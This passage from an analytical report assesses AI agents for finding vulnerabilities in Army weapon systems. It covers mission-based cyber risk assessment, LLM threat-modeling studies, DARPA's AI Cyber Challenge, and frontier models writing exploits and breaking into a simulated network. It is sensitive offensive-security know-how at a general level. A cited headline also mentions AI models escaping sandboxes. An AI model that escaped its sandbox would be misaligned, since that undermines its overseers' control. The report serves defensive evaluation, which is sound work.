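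The effect on cyber testing is uncertain. DOT&E abolished the directorate that covered missile defense, but it set up a new cyber unit and staffed it faster than most of the office. DOT&E mainly oversees tests that the armed services' own test organizations carry out, so the cuts don't directly reduce the number of testers attacking weapons. The cuts do weaken the independent check on whether those tests are good enough. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that staff told GAO they now had more programs to cover, some in fields they didn't know well, such as electronic warfare. GAO described a greater risk of undocumented flaws reaching troops but, as Defense News points out, didn't identify a case where this had happened.

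Meanwhile, the department is adopting weapons faster. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one fast-track route. Fewer overseers and faster purchases make automated testing more attractive. DOT&E, like AvMC, has looked for ways to automate testing, and it started before the cuts. Congress funded its research into tools for red teams in fiscal 2024. The office surveyed national laboratories, universities and companies for ways to automate red teams' work with AI, held demonstrations, and expected to start using some of the tools in early fiscal 2025, according to HigherGov's *Operational Test and Evaluation*.

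### New links between old systems

The Army is also changing the weapons that testers have to examine. In May 2026, engineers from about 20 companies gathered at Fort Carson, Colorado, for Operation Jailbreak, an Army effort to make its missile systems, tanks and drones exchange data. Some of this equipment was designed in the 1980s or earlier. More than 50 companies and hundreds of engineers eventually took part, according to DefenseScoop's *Operation Jailbreak* (2026).

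To take part, companies had to reveal their products' *interfaces*, the points where one system passes data to another, but not their inner workings. The engineers began with air defense and defense against drones. Some of the newly connected systems have gone to the Middle East, and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll wanted most of the updates to arrive there within 30 days.

Faster data sharing could save lives, since a launcher warned by someone else's radar has more time to react. But every link is also a possible route for an attack. Suppose a drone detector starts sending tracks to a missile launcher's control station. An attacker who previously had to break into the station directly might now get in through a weakness in the detector, even if the launcher's own software hasn't changed. GAO warned in 2018 that connecting a secure new weapon to an older, less secure one puts the new one at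 risk.

Doubling the number of systems from 10 to 20 raises the number of pairs that could exchange data from 45 to 190. A test of one weapon by itself may miss a system vulnerability, such as a weakness that exists only in a pair. Attackers can also combine several flaws that are minor on their own.

A common interface, which Operation Jailbreak is meant to encourage, should help with this because testers can examine one shared, documented interface more thoroughly than dozens of custom ones. But a flaw in the shared interface could affect every system that uses it.

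DefenseScoop doesn't report any security problem with the new links, or describe any cyber testing of them. The schedule is still a concern, because officials from one weapon program told GAO that fully testing a single software patch can take months, and Driscoll wanted most of the updates delivered within a month. If the Army keeps connecting systems at this speed, it will have to either test much faster or accept more risk. An agent that could recheck an interface after every change would help, provided it had access to the software on both sides.

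### Undiscovered, late or unrepaired

A weapon can enter service with a vulnerability because nobody found it, because somebody found it too late to fix it easily, or because somebody found it and nobody fixed it. Faster discovery, which Seekr is selling, would help much more with some of these problems than with others.

Seekr's agents would help most with flaws that nobody has found. GAO concluded in 2018 that the vulnerabilities the Defense Department knew about were probably a small part of the total. The evidence for this is strong but indirect, because nobody can count undiscovered flaws. Auditors infer them from untested weapons, tests that ended early and types of attack that no one tried. Slow manual analysis may be part of the problem, as Seekr says, but auditors put more emphasis on testers' lack of access, time and staff. Agents could make up for some of the shortage of time and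 staff, but they couldn't examine a network that a contractor has closed to testers.

Until about 2014, many weapon programs had no high-level cybersecurity requirements, and test officials told GAO that program offices tried to avoid cyber assessments. Testers therefore first examined weapons near the end of development, when adding security is harder and more expensive. The department has since changed its rules to require attention to cybersecurity throughout development. In a separate review of weapons testing, GAO still found that testers needed to be involved in planning how to buy a weapon. The department fully agreed with seven of that review's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

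An agent could find flaws earlier if programmers ran it on each new version of the code. The Army's 2024 request for an LLM tool had this aim. But contractors and program offices would have to give the agent access from the start, and they have often been reluctant to do that for human testers.

Finding flaws faster would help least with those already known but not repaired. One program in GAO's 2018 audit had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control again. Officials said they had identified a solution but hadn't put it in place because of contractor error. Another team exploited ten vulnerabilities that previous assessments had identified. GAO doesn't give an overall repair rate, so these cases don't show how common the problem is.

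Patches can be delayed for legitimate reasons. Changing one component of a weapon can disrupt others, and a bad patch is far more dangerous in a missile than in email software. One weapon program was supposed to install patches within 21 days, but testing them could take months. Some weapons can receive new software only at particular locations. For engineers facing these delays, finding vulnerabilities faster would mostly add to the backlog of unfixed ones.

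Agents might still help indirectly by producing better evidence. Program officials sometimes dismissed test results as unrealistic, but a working exploit they can watch on their own equipment is harder to dismiss than a written warning. The exploit could also help them decide which flaws to fix first, if it shows that a flaw would stop the weapon from performing its mission.

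## How analysts look for weaknesses and what agents could take over

A weapon program with many known flaws and a limited budget has to decide which to repair first. To inform that choice, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, requires a *mission-based cyber risk assessment*, in which analysts trace possible attacks through a system to their effect on the unit's task. This assessment is probably the closest official counterpart to the search for "mission vulnerabilities" that Seekr has promised.

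Seekr has not published a design for its Army agents. The division of work between agents and people described below is a reconstruction based on the department's procedure and on which parts of it an LLM with tools could plausibly do. Seekr may be building something narrower.

### Why severity scores are not enough

One method for these assessments, the cyber table-top, dates from 2014. Lockheed Martin's Katie Premore explains in *Using the Cyber Table Top Process to Perform a Cyber Risk Assessment* that scanning tools and checklists had overwhelmed defense customers with possible vulnerabilities without identifying which ones could make a mission fail.

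Analysts often rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how badly the attack would harm the affected software, but not what the software is used for.

Consider a fictional air-defense battery that protects an airfield from missiles. Analysts have found two flaws:

- Flaw A is in a server that keeps track of spare parts. An attacker could easily take full control of the server from a different network, without a password, so the flaw scores 9.8. The analysts guess that there is a 0.30 chance of an enemy using it during the mission. Losing the server would slow repairs and cost the battery 5% of its capability, meaning the share of incoming missiles that it can normally stop.
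- Flaw B is in the software that passes the radar's data to the launchers. An attacker could interrupt this software briefly but couldn't read or change any data, so the flaw scores only 5.3. The analysts put the chance of use at 0.10. An interruption during a missile attack would cost 60% of the battery's capability, because the launchers would have no targets.

Multiplying the chance by the damage gives an expected loss of 0.015 for flaw A and 0.06 for flaw B. Flaw B does four times as much damage on average, but a repair list sorted by severity would put it last.

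The probabilities are guesses, but a bad guess doesn't always change the order. Flaw B costs 12 times as much as A, so A comes first only if its chance of use is more than 12 times B's:

| Chance of A | Chance of B | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Repair first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.060 | B |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.060 | B |
| 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.015 | Tie |
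| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 0.030 | Tie |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.030 | A |

If the analysts are right about B, it still ranks first even if an enemy is certain to use A. But analysts can easily misjudge an enemy's plans by a factor of four, and if they have overestimated B's chance by more than that, their ranking is wrong.

The estimate of damage matters just as much. If the crew could read targets to the launchers over the radio, losing the data link might reduce capability by only 12%. B's expected loss would then fall to 0.012, and A would come first. Somebody has to ask the crew about that fallback because no scanner could detect it.

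### What the department requires

*Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a Department of War manual, contains the current rules. It took effect on 25 February 2026, four weeks after Seekr's announcement, but the requirement for the assessments is older. The manual covers all the department's systems, including weapons already in service when they undergo certain changes.

Analysts must use the latest information on the design and its critical functions, the places where an attacker could get in, known vulnerabilities, threat intelligence and earlier test results. They also need the plan for responding to an attack and at least one mission to examine.

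The department allows different methods, but all of them must include a wargame that brings together operators, design engineers and people representing attackers and defenders. An agent could therefore contribute to an assessment but couldn't carry one out alone. However, the department tells programs to make full use of automated analysis when they plan cyber tests.

Its example of a suitable method is the cyber table-top, a discussion exercise in which nobody attacks the actual weapon. The Department of War's *Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) divides the participants into three teams. A control team organizes the exercise and the analysis. An operational team of users, maintainers and engineers plans a realistic mission. An opposing force, usually four to eight specialists, plans cyberattacks to stop it. The department suggests red-team members for the opposing force, so the Army's threat-emulation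 teams, which Seekr names as users of its agents, would fit that role.

Preparation typically takes 30 to 60 days, the exercise three to five days, and the analysis another 30 to 60 days, followed by reporting. An agent could therefore save the most time before and after the exercise, when people mostly read, write and cross-check documents. However, these are calendar days, and people spend part of that time waiting for the next meeting or an engineer's answer.

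Some of the work is already automated. The Army's Redstone Test Center, on the same base as AvMC, helped develop a tool that organizes notes, calculates risk scores and generates reports. The tool is free for Department users. Seekr's agents would have to improve on it, which is harder than improving on manual analysis.

### Mission tasks

The assessment starts with a mission, because the same fault can be harmless in one operation and disastrous in another. The department's sample scenario is a 24-hour drone watch over a fictional terrorist camp that a leader may visit. Planners specify the flight times, the number of working drones and the hours available for maintenance between flights, so the teams can judge whether a two-hour failure would ruin the mission or fall in a gap between flights.

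Analysts then break the mission into tasks and identify the equipment each task depends on. The air-defense battery has to detect a missile, identify it, choose a launcher and guide the interceptor. Detection depends on the radar, and the choice of launcher depends on the control station and its data links. *Assessment of Mission Risk* applies similar reasoning to a ground movement of troops. It first models the activities and then models how a breach of communications would affect them.

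An agent could draft this breakdown from requirements documents, operating manuals and network diagrams. It could also flag a task with no supporting equipment, which suggests a gap in the documents. People would still choose the mission, decide which tasks are essential and check whether crews work the way the manual describes.

The Air Force already divides some flight-test work like this. According to Eglin Air Force Base's *From weeks to minutes*, engineers give an AI tool their usual reference documents, and it drafts test documents by following fixed procedures. The engineers then review and refine the drafts. This works well when a reviewer can compare a draft with its sources, but less well when the important fact, such as a crew's unofficial workaround, isn't in any document.

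### Components and data flows

Analysts next map how data moves between components. The department's minimum list of information for each system includes wiring and network diagrams, connections, communication protocols, software versions, maintenance procedures and known vulnerabilities that nobody plans to fix. It also covers outside dependencies, such as a cloud service or a contractor's repair site.

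An agent could read hundreds of interface documents, map the links they describe and list contradictions, such as one document describing a link as one-way while another shows data returning along it. This work is tedious for people but suits a machine that can keep rereading the same files. However, an LLM may fill a gap with a plausible connection that doesn't exist, so engineers should require a source for every link on the map and check the doubtful ones on the equipment.

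Other tools could supply some of the missing information. Army computer scientists describe a machine-learning tool that looks for malicious code in compiled software (Hochenberg, 2026, *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum*). It identifies possible risks in minutes, while manual analysis can take weeks per file. Its developers also want it to explain its findings, which would help reviewers decide what to examine further.

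Mapping how a system's parts connect can change which ones appear risky. *SCRM* (2026) modeled a satellite communications system with 19 modules and 36 links. Without knock-on effects, 16 modules were below the risk threshold, but when the model included effects spreading from one module to another, all 19 were above it. The paper concluded that defenders should also secure modules that play no part in the mission, because attackers can use them as stepping stones.

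The same result illustrates a weakness of such models, because a threshold that every module exceeds can't help anyone decide what to repair first. How far trouble spreads in the model depends on the modelers' assumptions, so an agent that built a similar model would need engineers to check how easily an attacker could really move between modules.

People also have to decide what the assessment covers. Leaving out a neighboring radar makes the work manageable, but analysts will miss any attack that starts there. They may have to leave a system out because they can't get data on it. The department now tells programs to seek design information from contractors and, where applicable, source code or the right to reverse-engineer software, but older contracts may not provide these rights.

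Secrecy is another constraint. The department recommends holding table-tops at the Secret level while the sensitivity of possible vulnerabilities is uncertain, even if all the engineering documents are unclassified. It also warns that a collection of vulnerabilities may be more sensitive than each one alone. An agent that gathers a weapon's documents and lists ways to defeat it would produce such a collection, so the Army would need to protect the agent's working files as carefully as the final report.

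### Attack paths

The opposing force uses the map to plan attacks. An attacker normally gains access, moves to another part of the system and then causes an effect, such as blocking messages or corrupting data. The plan has to be plausible, but nobody has to prove beforehand that it works.

An agent could propose many such paths and check each stage against the map. It would need the known vulnerabilities, threat intelligence and, ideally, reports from red teams that attacked similar equipment. Finding new flaws in code is a separate task, and its results would be used as input to this one. The department is also developing a library of past attacks, with identifying details removed, for teams to reuse. The library could help Seekr fine-tune a model, but its software is still immature.

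A team of agents for AvMC could divide the work into roles similar to those another agency has described. A Defense Logistics Agency request for cybersecurity agents, reposted by G2Xchange, includes a planner, an analyst that interprets scan results, a programmer that writes and runs code in a simulated environment, and a researcher that looks up vulnerabilities. The agency says the feasibility is not fully established.

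Two flaws on the same attack path can be worse together than their separate scores suggest. Suppose an attacker can reach flaw B only by first taking over the spare-parts server through flaw A. Repairing B still prevents an expected loss of 0.06, but repairing A prevents both losses, a total of 0.075, so A should now be repaired first. An agent that searches for such chains could correct a ranking that treats every flaw separately.

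The department's method deals with this indirectly. Analysts use a separate sheet to record ways of gaining access, which they don't score for mission impact. They later combine attacks into short scenarios for the final report. They can also rate an attack as less likely if access is difficult. An agent could test far more combinations than a small team, but people would have to decide which adversary to assume and what that adversary already knows.

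More attacks also don't automatically make a better exercise, because the department wants a representative set and each attack takes up to 20 minutes to explain and debate. If an agent proposed 500 attacks, a team spending 20 minutes on each for six hours a day would need about 28 days to discuss them all. The agent would have to group similar attacks and discard weak ones, and a specialist would have to check that it hadn't discarded something important.

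### The exercise

During the exercise, the opposing force presents its attacks and the operational team explains how it would respond. An attack that looks serious on a diagram may be trivial because the crew would notice it and switch to a backup. The discussion can also reveal a worse attack than the one proposed. Early table-tops drew attention to USB flash drives, a threat the department hadn't considered.

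An agent could take notes, answer questions about the design and suggest variations as the discussion develops. Johns Hopkins APL, a research laboratory, has been working on adding LLMs to a military simulation program to make wargames more efficient. But having an LLM play the crew in a table-top exercise would defeat much of the purpose, because the teams want to learn what real operators and maintainers would do.

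Another risk is that people will discuss only the agent's suggestions. The opposing force could reduce that risk by writing its own attacks before reading the agent's list. The Army could then compare the two lists for an easy indication of whether the agent adds anything.

### Scores and the ranked list

After the exercise, a data analyst turns the notes into a table with one row per attack. This takes up to three weeks, and the department advises against delay because memories fade. The participants then correct the table and score the attacks, usually in three meetings of up to three days each. An agent could probably produce a first draft of the table overnight.

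Analysts typically give each attack a score from 1 to 5 for mission impact and another for likelihood, then plot both on a grid. In the department's sample scale, a delay of less than five minutes scores 1 for impact, and one of more than two and a half hours scores 5. That might suit a drone patrol, but for a battery facing a missile minutes away, a five-minute delay could be the worst possible result. Only people who understand the mission can set the scale. The department advises them not to set it too late, because the team may start inflating or deflating scores to get the result it wants.

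The likelihood score usually combines the cost of an attack with its chance of success. It doesn't measure how likely an enemy is to attempt the attack. The 0.10 chance for flaw B includes both the attempt and its success, so the team can't get it from the likelihood score alone. The team would also need intelligence about the enemy, which the Department of War acknowledges is often limited.

The department considers testing the most effective way to resolve doubts about a table-top's findings. If an agent wrote an exploit and ran it successfully on a faithful copy of the battery's software, the analysts would know that the attack works, but they would still have to guess whether an enemy would find the flaw, gain access and choose to use it.

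An agent could also apply the agreed scale to every row and point out inconsistencies, such as two attacks with the same effect but different scores. It could recalculate the ranking under many probabilities, as in the two-flaw table, and identify which decisions depend on a doubtful guess. To do this, it would need the completed table and the analysts' reasons for each score.

Finally, the analysts recommend testing an attack, mitigating it, accepting the risk or studying it further. In the Mordor example, they accept the risk that fake emails or websites will trick drone operators into revealing their passwords. An agent could draft the recommendations and estimate the effect of each repair. Program officials should still decide whether to accept a risk, because they know what else the money could buy and are accountable for the weapon.

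The department also describes a one-day "mini" table-top for judging the mission risk of vulnerabilities that testers have already found. This may be the easiest place to introduce Seekr's agents. They could search a small system for flaws and trace the likely effects. The system's operators and maintainers could then spend a day deciding which results matter.

### What studies of LLMs have found

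Researchers have tested LLMs on several parts of this process, mostly on systems other than weapons. Radaideh and Khreis (2026), in *SMSI*, come closest to automating a whole chain of steps, from a system diagram to a ranked list of safeguards. They built their pipeline as a course project at the University of Ottawa and tested it on a fictional medical gateway that connects bedside devices to a cloud service.

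The software first identifies the gateway's nine components, including an operating system, a database and a web server, from the diagram. It looks up each component in a public database and finds 199 known vulnerabilities, 65 of them in the operating system. Neither step uses AI. Language models then match the vulnerabilities to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of how attackers behave. Finally, the software matches those techniques to safeguards from a government catalog and ranks the results.

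Radaideh and Khreis tested how well an LLM, Gemma-4 26B, matches vulnerabilities to techniques, using 419 flaws that attackers are known to have used. The model's first answer was correct for 51.8% of the flaws. At least one of its top five answers was correct for 78.3%, but those answers included only 35.4% of the techniques that experts had listed. An analyst could use the answers as suggestions but would miss many techniques by relying on them alone.

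The best result for finding safeguards came from SecureBERT, a model that compares the meaning of passages and is not an LLM of the kind that runs an agent. In a test on 94 attack techniques, a correct safeguard appeared in its top ten suggestions for 79.8% of the techniques, and its first suggestion was correct for 44.7%. This test was separate from the medical gateway and doesn't measure performance on it.

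Fine-tuning made SecureBERT worse at this task, reducing the top-ten score from 0.798 to 0.500. Radaideh and Khreis suggest that the model learned the peculiarities of a small training set. A modern LLM might respond differently, but Seekr still has reason to compare any model it fine-tunes on scarce weapon data with the original model.

The software's final ranking uses severity scores, so it could easily put flaw A above flaw B in the air-defense example. Radaideh and Khreis propose adding each component's importance and exposure in future work. They also say the software replaces days of expert analysis, but they haven't yet tested whether it reduces analysts' workload.

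*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) found similar limits when it tested eight models in 52 configurations on threats to 5G phone networks. The models had to classify threats under STRIDE, a scheme whose categories include impersonating a user and tampering with data. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to make them reliable for threat modeling. The test also covered only a small part of an analyst's job, since the models didn't have to estimate what an attack would do to a mission.

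*CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) tests LLMs on more realistic tasks, modeled on the work of professional threat researchers. The LLMs substantially reduced analysts' workload but had trouble deciding which reports to pursue and identifying attackers' techniques. A company has still added the paper's agent to its daily work, where people can check its output. This is decent evidence that an imperfect agent can be useful, at least when its users treat its answers as drafts.

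In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (2025), practitioners reviewed an LLM's risk assessment of forestry machines. Nine participants thought an LLM would be useful for criticizing an existing assessment, and nine noticed that information was missing from the LLM's assessment. The LLM assigned each threat to a single machine even though the machines depend on one another. The same mistake in an assessment of a missile battery would hide vulnerabilities in the system as a whole.

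The evidence is more encouraging for consistency. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), a survey, describes a study that compared risk assessments of embedded systems by LLMs and experts. Step-by-step prompting showed potential to make assessments more consistent and reliable. This would help a team scoring hundreds of attacks, though a model can make the same mistake every time.

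Several of these results probably understate what the best current models can do. Gemma-4 26B, for example, is small enough to run on a local machine. But if the Army keeps weapon data on air-gapped computers, it may not be able to use the strongest commercial models, and results from smaller models would then be more relevant.

### Judging an agent's threat model

There was no agreed benchmark for judging threat models when *ThreMoLIA* (2025) appeared. Researchers usually compare an LLM's output with an expert's, but experts can miss threats too. Some use even weaker answer keys. *Auspex* (2025) describes a project that fine-tuned and tested an LLM on 50 banking systems, using threats generated by Microsoft's threat-modeling software and countermeasures written by an LLM. A high score there would largely mean that one program's output matched that of others. *Auspex* also notes that the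 earlier studies it reviews don't indicate whether working threat modelers found the tools valuable.

The medical gateway was synthetic, which further limits it as evidence about weapons. Radaideh and Khreis drew the diagram themselves, so it was complete and named the exact product for every component. A real weapon may contain controllers that its own program office doesn't know about. The gateway also used common open-source products with entries in a public vulnerability database. A search for a missile's custom software might return nothing, but that would be weak evidence that the software was safe.

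The gateway test included no nurses who could notice a fault or switch to paper records, so it couldn't measure how an attack would affect patients. No one attacked the gateway to see which of the 199 vulnerabilities could be exploited in that setup, either. An agent could do well on such a system and still misjudge how likely an attack on a Patriot battery is and how much damage it would do.

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) offers a better approach, checking threat models against software with known flaws. AvMC could do something similar with old weapon tests. It could give an agent only the documents available before a red team's attack, ask for a ranked list of attack paths, and compare the list with what the red team later achieved. The comparison would be imperfect because red teams miss flaws too, and the Army would have to keep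 the test reports out of the agent's training data. But it would be based on real attacks on a real weapon, and the Army already has the records.

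## What controlled tests show about AI agents finding vulnerabilities

Seekr has also promised agents that find flaws in code and write exploits for them. Researchers have tested AI agents much more thoroughly on this work than on threat modeling, and the agents have done far better at it. By late 2026 the best general-purpose models could find unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and write working exploits. But nearly all the public evidence comes from ordinary software and office networks, and very little comes from equipment like radars or launchers, or from fine-tuned models of the kind Seekr plans to build.

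### How an agent searches for flaws

The standard automatic method, *fuzzing*, feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones make it fail. A fuzzer aimed at the ambulance service's dispatch program would take a normal call record, change characters and lengthen fields, and soon produce the overlong address that causes the crash. Fuzzing requires no understanding of the program, but it does require a *harness*, a small piece of code that passes each input to the part under test. Engineers usually also build in a *sanitizer*, a tool that reports memory errors and other faults that might not cause a visible crash.

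Fuzzing works badly when a program rejects most inputs. Suppose each call record ends with a 32-bit checksum, a number the program calculates from the record's contents to detect damage. A randomly altered record has about one chance in 4.3 billion of passing the check. At 1,000 tries a second, one record would get through about every 50 days, and it probably wouldn't trigger the bug. An engineer can write a generator that calculates the right checksum, but has to do this for every format.

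An agent can read the code that performs the check and write the generator itself. Team Atlanta's *MLLA* describes a system in which five agents divide the work. The first starts from the harness and identifies the functions that handle outside data. The second traces which functions call which and marks risky operations, such as running a system command. The third looks up code for the others. The fourth assesses whether a marked spot could be a real flaw and lists the conditions an input must meet. The fifth writes a short program that produces such inputs. The system runs them, and a crash or a sanitizer's report confirms the flaw. If neither occurs, the agent can use the result to revise its attempt.

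Agents and fuzzers complement each other. An agent is slow but can work out what a valid file looks like, and a fuzzer can then produce thousands of variations on it. Even an agent's failed attempt may get the fuzzer past a check that had blocked it. Team Atlanta confirmed that MLLA helped find at least seven flaws during the competition it was built for. The true number could be higher, because the team switched off most of its logging to save money.

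### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

That competition was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2023 to August 2025 with a government health research agency. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. The most detailed analysis is *SoK* (2026), by Zhang, Park and colleagues, who had the organizers' database and all seven finalists' code. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they are frank about what went wrong.

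In the final, each team's system worked for about 143 hours without human help. It examined copies of real open-source programs, from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines long, in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. The organizers wrote most of these by hand, modeling them on past flaws, so that a language model couldn't reproduce the answer from its training data. The systems had to search a whole program in some tasks and only a recent change in others. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

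A team earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a repair. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and inaccurate ones reduced the team's score.

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% and repaired 25%. A user with only one of the systems would have found fewer flaws. Even the winning system failed on every task from one large Java program because of a bug.

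The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 and Zhang and colleagues count 25. The counts may differ because DARPA published its figure as the competition ended. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found another 83 in widely used software by March 2026.

Language models account for only part of the competitors' results. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, which uses no AI, on the same programs, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Its task was easier than the competitors' because the researchers ran it only on harnesses that led to a flaw. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs.

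The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these to the language models. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks where the system had to check only a recent change. This is more encouraging for rechecking software after each update or new link between weapons, one of the Army's likely uses, than for searching all the code of an old missile system, where the agent would have no hint about where to look.

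Engineering problems hurt the teams more than any lack of intelligence in the agents. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the final. Another produced more than 1,200 inputs for a single flaw, then crashed because it had run out of computing resources. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a reliable system using only basic techniques would have placed in the top three. Seekr could easily face similar trouble with weapon software, which may need old build tools and unusual processors.

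Repairs were less reliable than discoveries. Zhang and colleagues gave two simple agents a working exploit for each planted flaw and asked for a repair. Both agents used a model from early 2025. The general coding agent produced 53 repairs that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers found 20 of them wrong. The agent specialized for security produced 57 passing repairs, of which 26 were wrong. Some of the wrong repairs hid the crash without removing its cause, while others changed what the program did. A repair to an image library, for example, stopped the crash but gave the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. A mistake like that in a missile's guidance software could be worse than the original flaw. Newer models probably do better, but an engineer would still need to review every repair.

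DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but a task could be much less than finding a flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives $152 as the cost of any scoring success, which could be a triggering input, a repair, a judgment on someone else's bug report, or a correct grouping of these. The teams spent $359,000 in all, including $82,000 on language models. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw.

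That is roughly a week's pay and overheads for an engineer who costs $250,000 a year, so it is still a good price. A single system might have done better on price, because the seven teams often found the same flaws. But the total leaves out two years of development and the work of preparing the programs for testing.

### The best results of 2026

The scores from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, as is an open-ended search reported in the paper on CyberGym, a benchmark built on flaws in open-source software. GPT-5, a 2025 model, searched the latest code of 431 projects with no hint that anything was wrong. It caused 56 crashes, and the researchers confirmed 22 previously unknown flaws.

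OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the best-documented results since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes its own tests, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives two of the scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside evaluation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra and its successor on a simulated company network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes those tests, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs.

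| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: write exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine | GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| The same kind of task with 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% |
| Irregular's tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation | GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
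| The same Irregular tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85% |
| Break into the Zero Energy network | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs |
| Break into the Zero Energy network | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Break into the Zero Energy network | GPT-5.6 Sol | No successful runs |

The drop from 100% to 39% is the most useful comparison for the Army. OpenAI built the newer test because it worried that Astra had seen material about the older flaws during training. The newer flaws may also be harder, but 39% is the better guide because software that only the Army and its contractors have seen is much more like the newer test.

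In both tests, the model is told what the flaw is and has to write an exploit for it, so they cover only the second half of what Seekr has promised. Astra has also done the first half, finding flaws. During the newer test, it found and used two that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by human experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. In a similar attack on an operating system, it gave an ordinary user's account full control.

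Irregular was more cautious. It found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". OpenAI also describes its browser and operating system as hardened, so the two may be using the word differently.

Anthropic's models may be just as good or better, but less detail is available about them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms the earlier Claude Opus 5 on almost every cyber test in the document. Anthropic has since reported that the next version, Mythos 5.2, is even better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

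Zero Energy tests something closer to Seekr's "system vulnerabilities". The designers of AISI's earlier simulated networks had planted a route for the attacker to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route. Its designers drew up a threat model and put the network through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). To succeed, a model had to discover how to combine weaknesses in different parts of the network into an attack. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

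A real intrusion would be harder than this test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of a security team matters less for Seekr's purpose, because an agent that looks for flaws with the owner's permission doesn't have to hide. The test also used a company network made of ordinary computers. A battery's network is smaller but has unusual equipment on it, so the result doesn't apply directly.

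### Programs without source code and embedded systems

The AI Cyber Challenge's programs all came with source code, as does V8, but weapon software often doesn't. In spring 2025 the Naval Air Systems Command asked small firms for a tool that could find and repair flaws in compiled programs. The request, Navy SBIR's *Binary-Level Automated Vulnerability Detection and Patching without Source Code* (2025), explains that source code is usually unavailable for weapon, control and communication systems whose software is proprietary. The Navy's criticism of current methods is close to Seekr's: they rely on manual work by experts and typically need the source code.

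The Navy set a goal of detecting more than 90% of flaws, known and unknown, with one product that works across different types of processor. A prospective bidder asked how firm the goal was, noting that the 2022 study the Navy cited had detected whether a program contained a flaw with 88% accuracy and identified which flaw with 77% accuracy. The bidder added that the study's data might have inflated those figures. The Navy replied that methods had improved since and that it still wanted 90% or more. The exchange is good evidence that the military needs such a tool, but it doesn't show whether one exists, because the Navy was paying for feasibility studies.

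Compiling a program removes most of the names and comments that make code readable. Analysts use tools to reconstruct an approximate version of the source code, which a language model can also read. But engineers normally add sanitizers, which detect faults that may not cause a crash, when they compile a program. Without the source, an agent may have to rely on visible crashes and will miss other faults.

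An earlier DARPA contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, also used compiled programs. It showed that automated systems could attack and repair software without human help in a simplified setting. The organizers wrote the programs for the contest, to run on an operating system of its own. The competing systems predated modern language models.

AISI's current tests include reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* combines reverse engineering with other skills, such as attacking websites and breaking codes, in its scores, so a model could be much better or worse at reverse engineering than it is on average.

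The evidence is thinner still for *firmware*, the software built into a device, and for real-time software, which has to respond within a fixed time. None of the scores above measures how well an agent finds flaws in either, or in industrial controllers. The AI Cyber Challenge came close, since its final included the core of FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and lwIP, networking software for such devices. But the organizers didn't supply harnesses for these two or for three other programs, and left all five out of the scoring.

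Some of the skill should carry over to embedded software, much of which is in C. An agent that can spot a missing length check in a browser can probably spot one in a radar's signal processor. Timing flaws are harder to confirm. If a pump controller fails only when two messages arrive within three milliseconds of each other, an agent might suspect this from the code, but it would need the controller, or a very accurate copy, to find out.

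### Fine-tuned models against general ones

Seekr intends to build and fine-tune its own models for this work. None of the tests above compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, so they provide no direct evidence that fine-tuning would help. The indirect evidence suggests that the choice of starting model matters more than fine-tuning.

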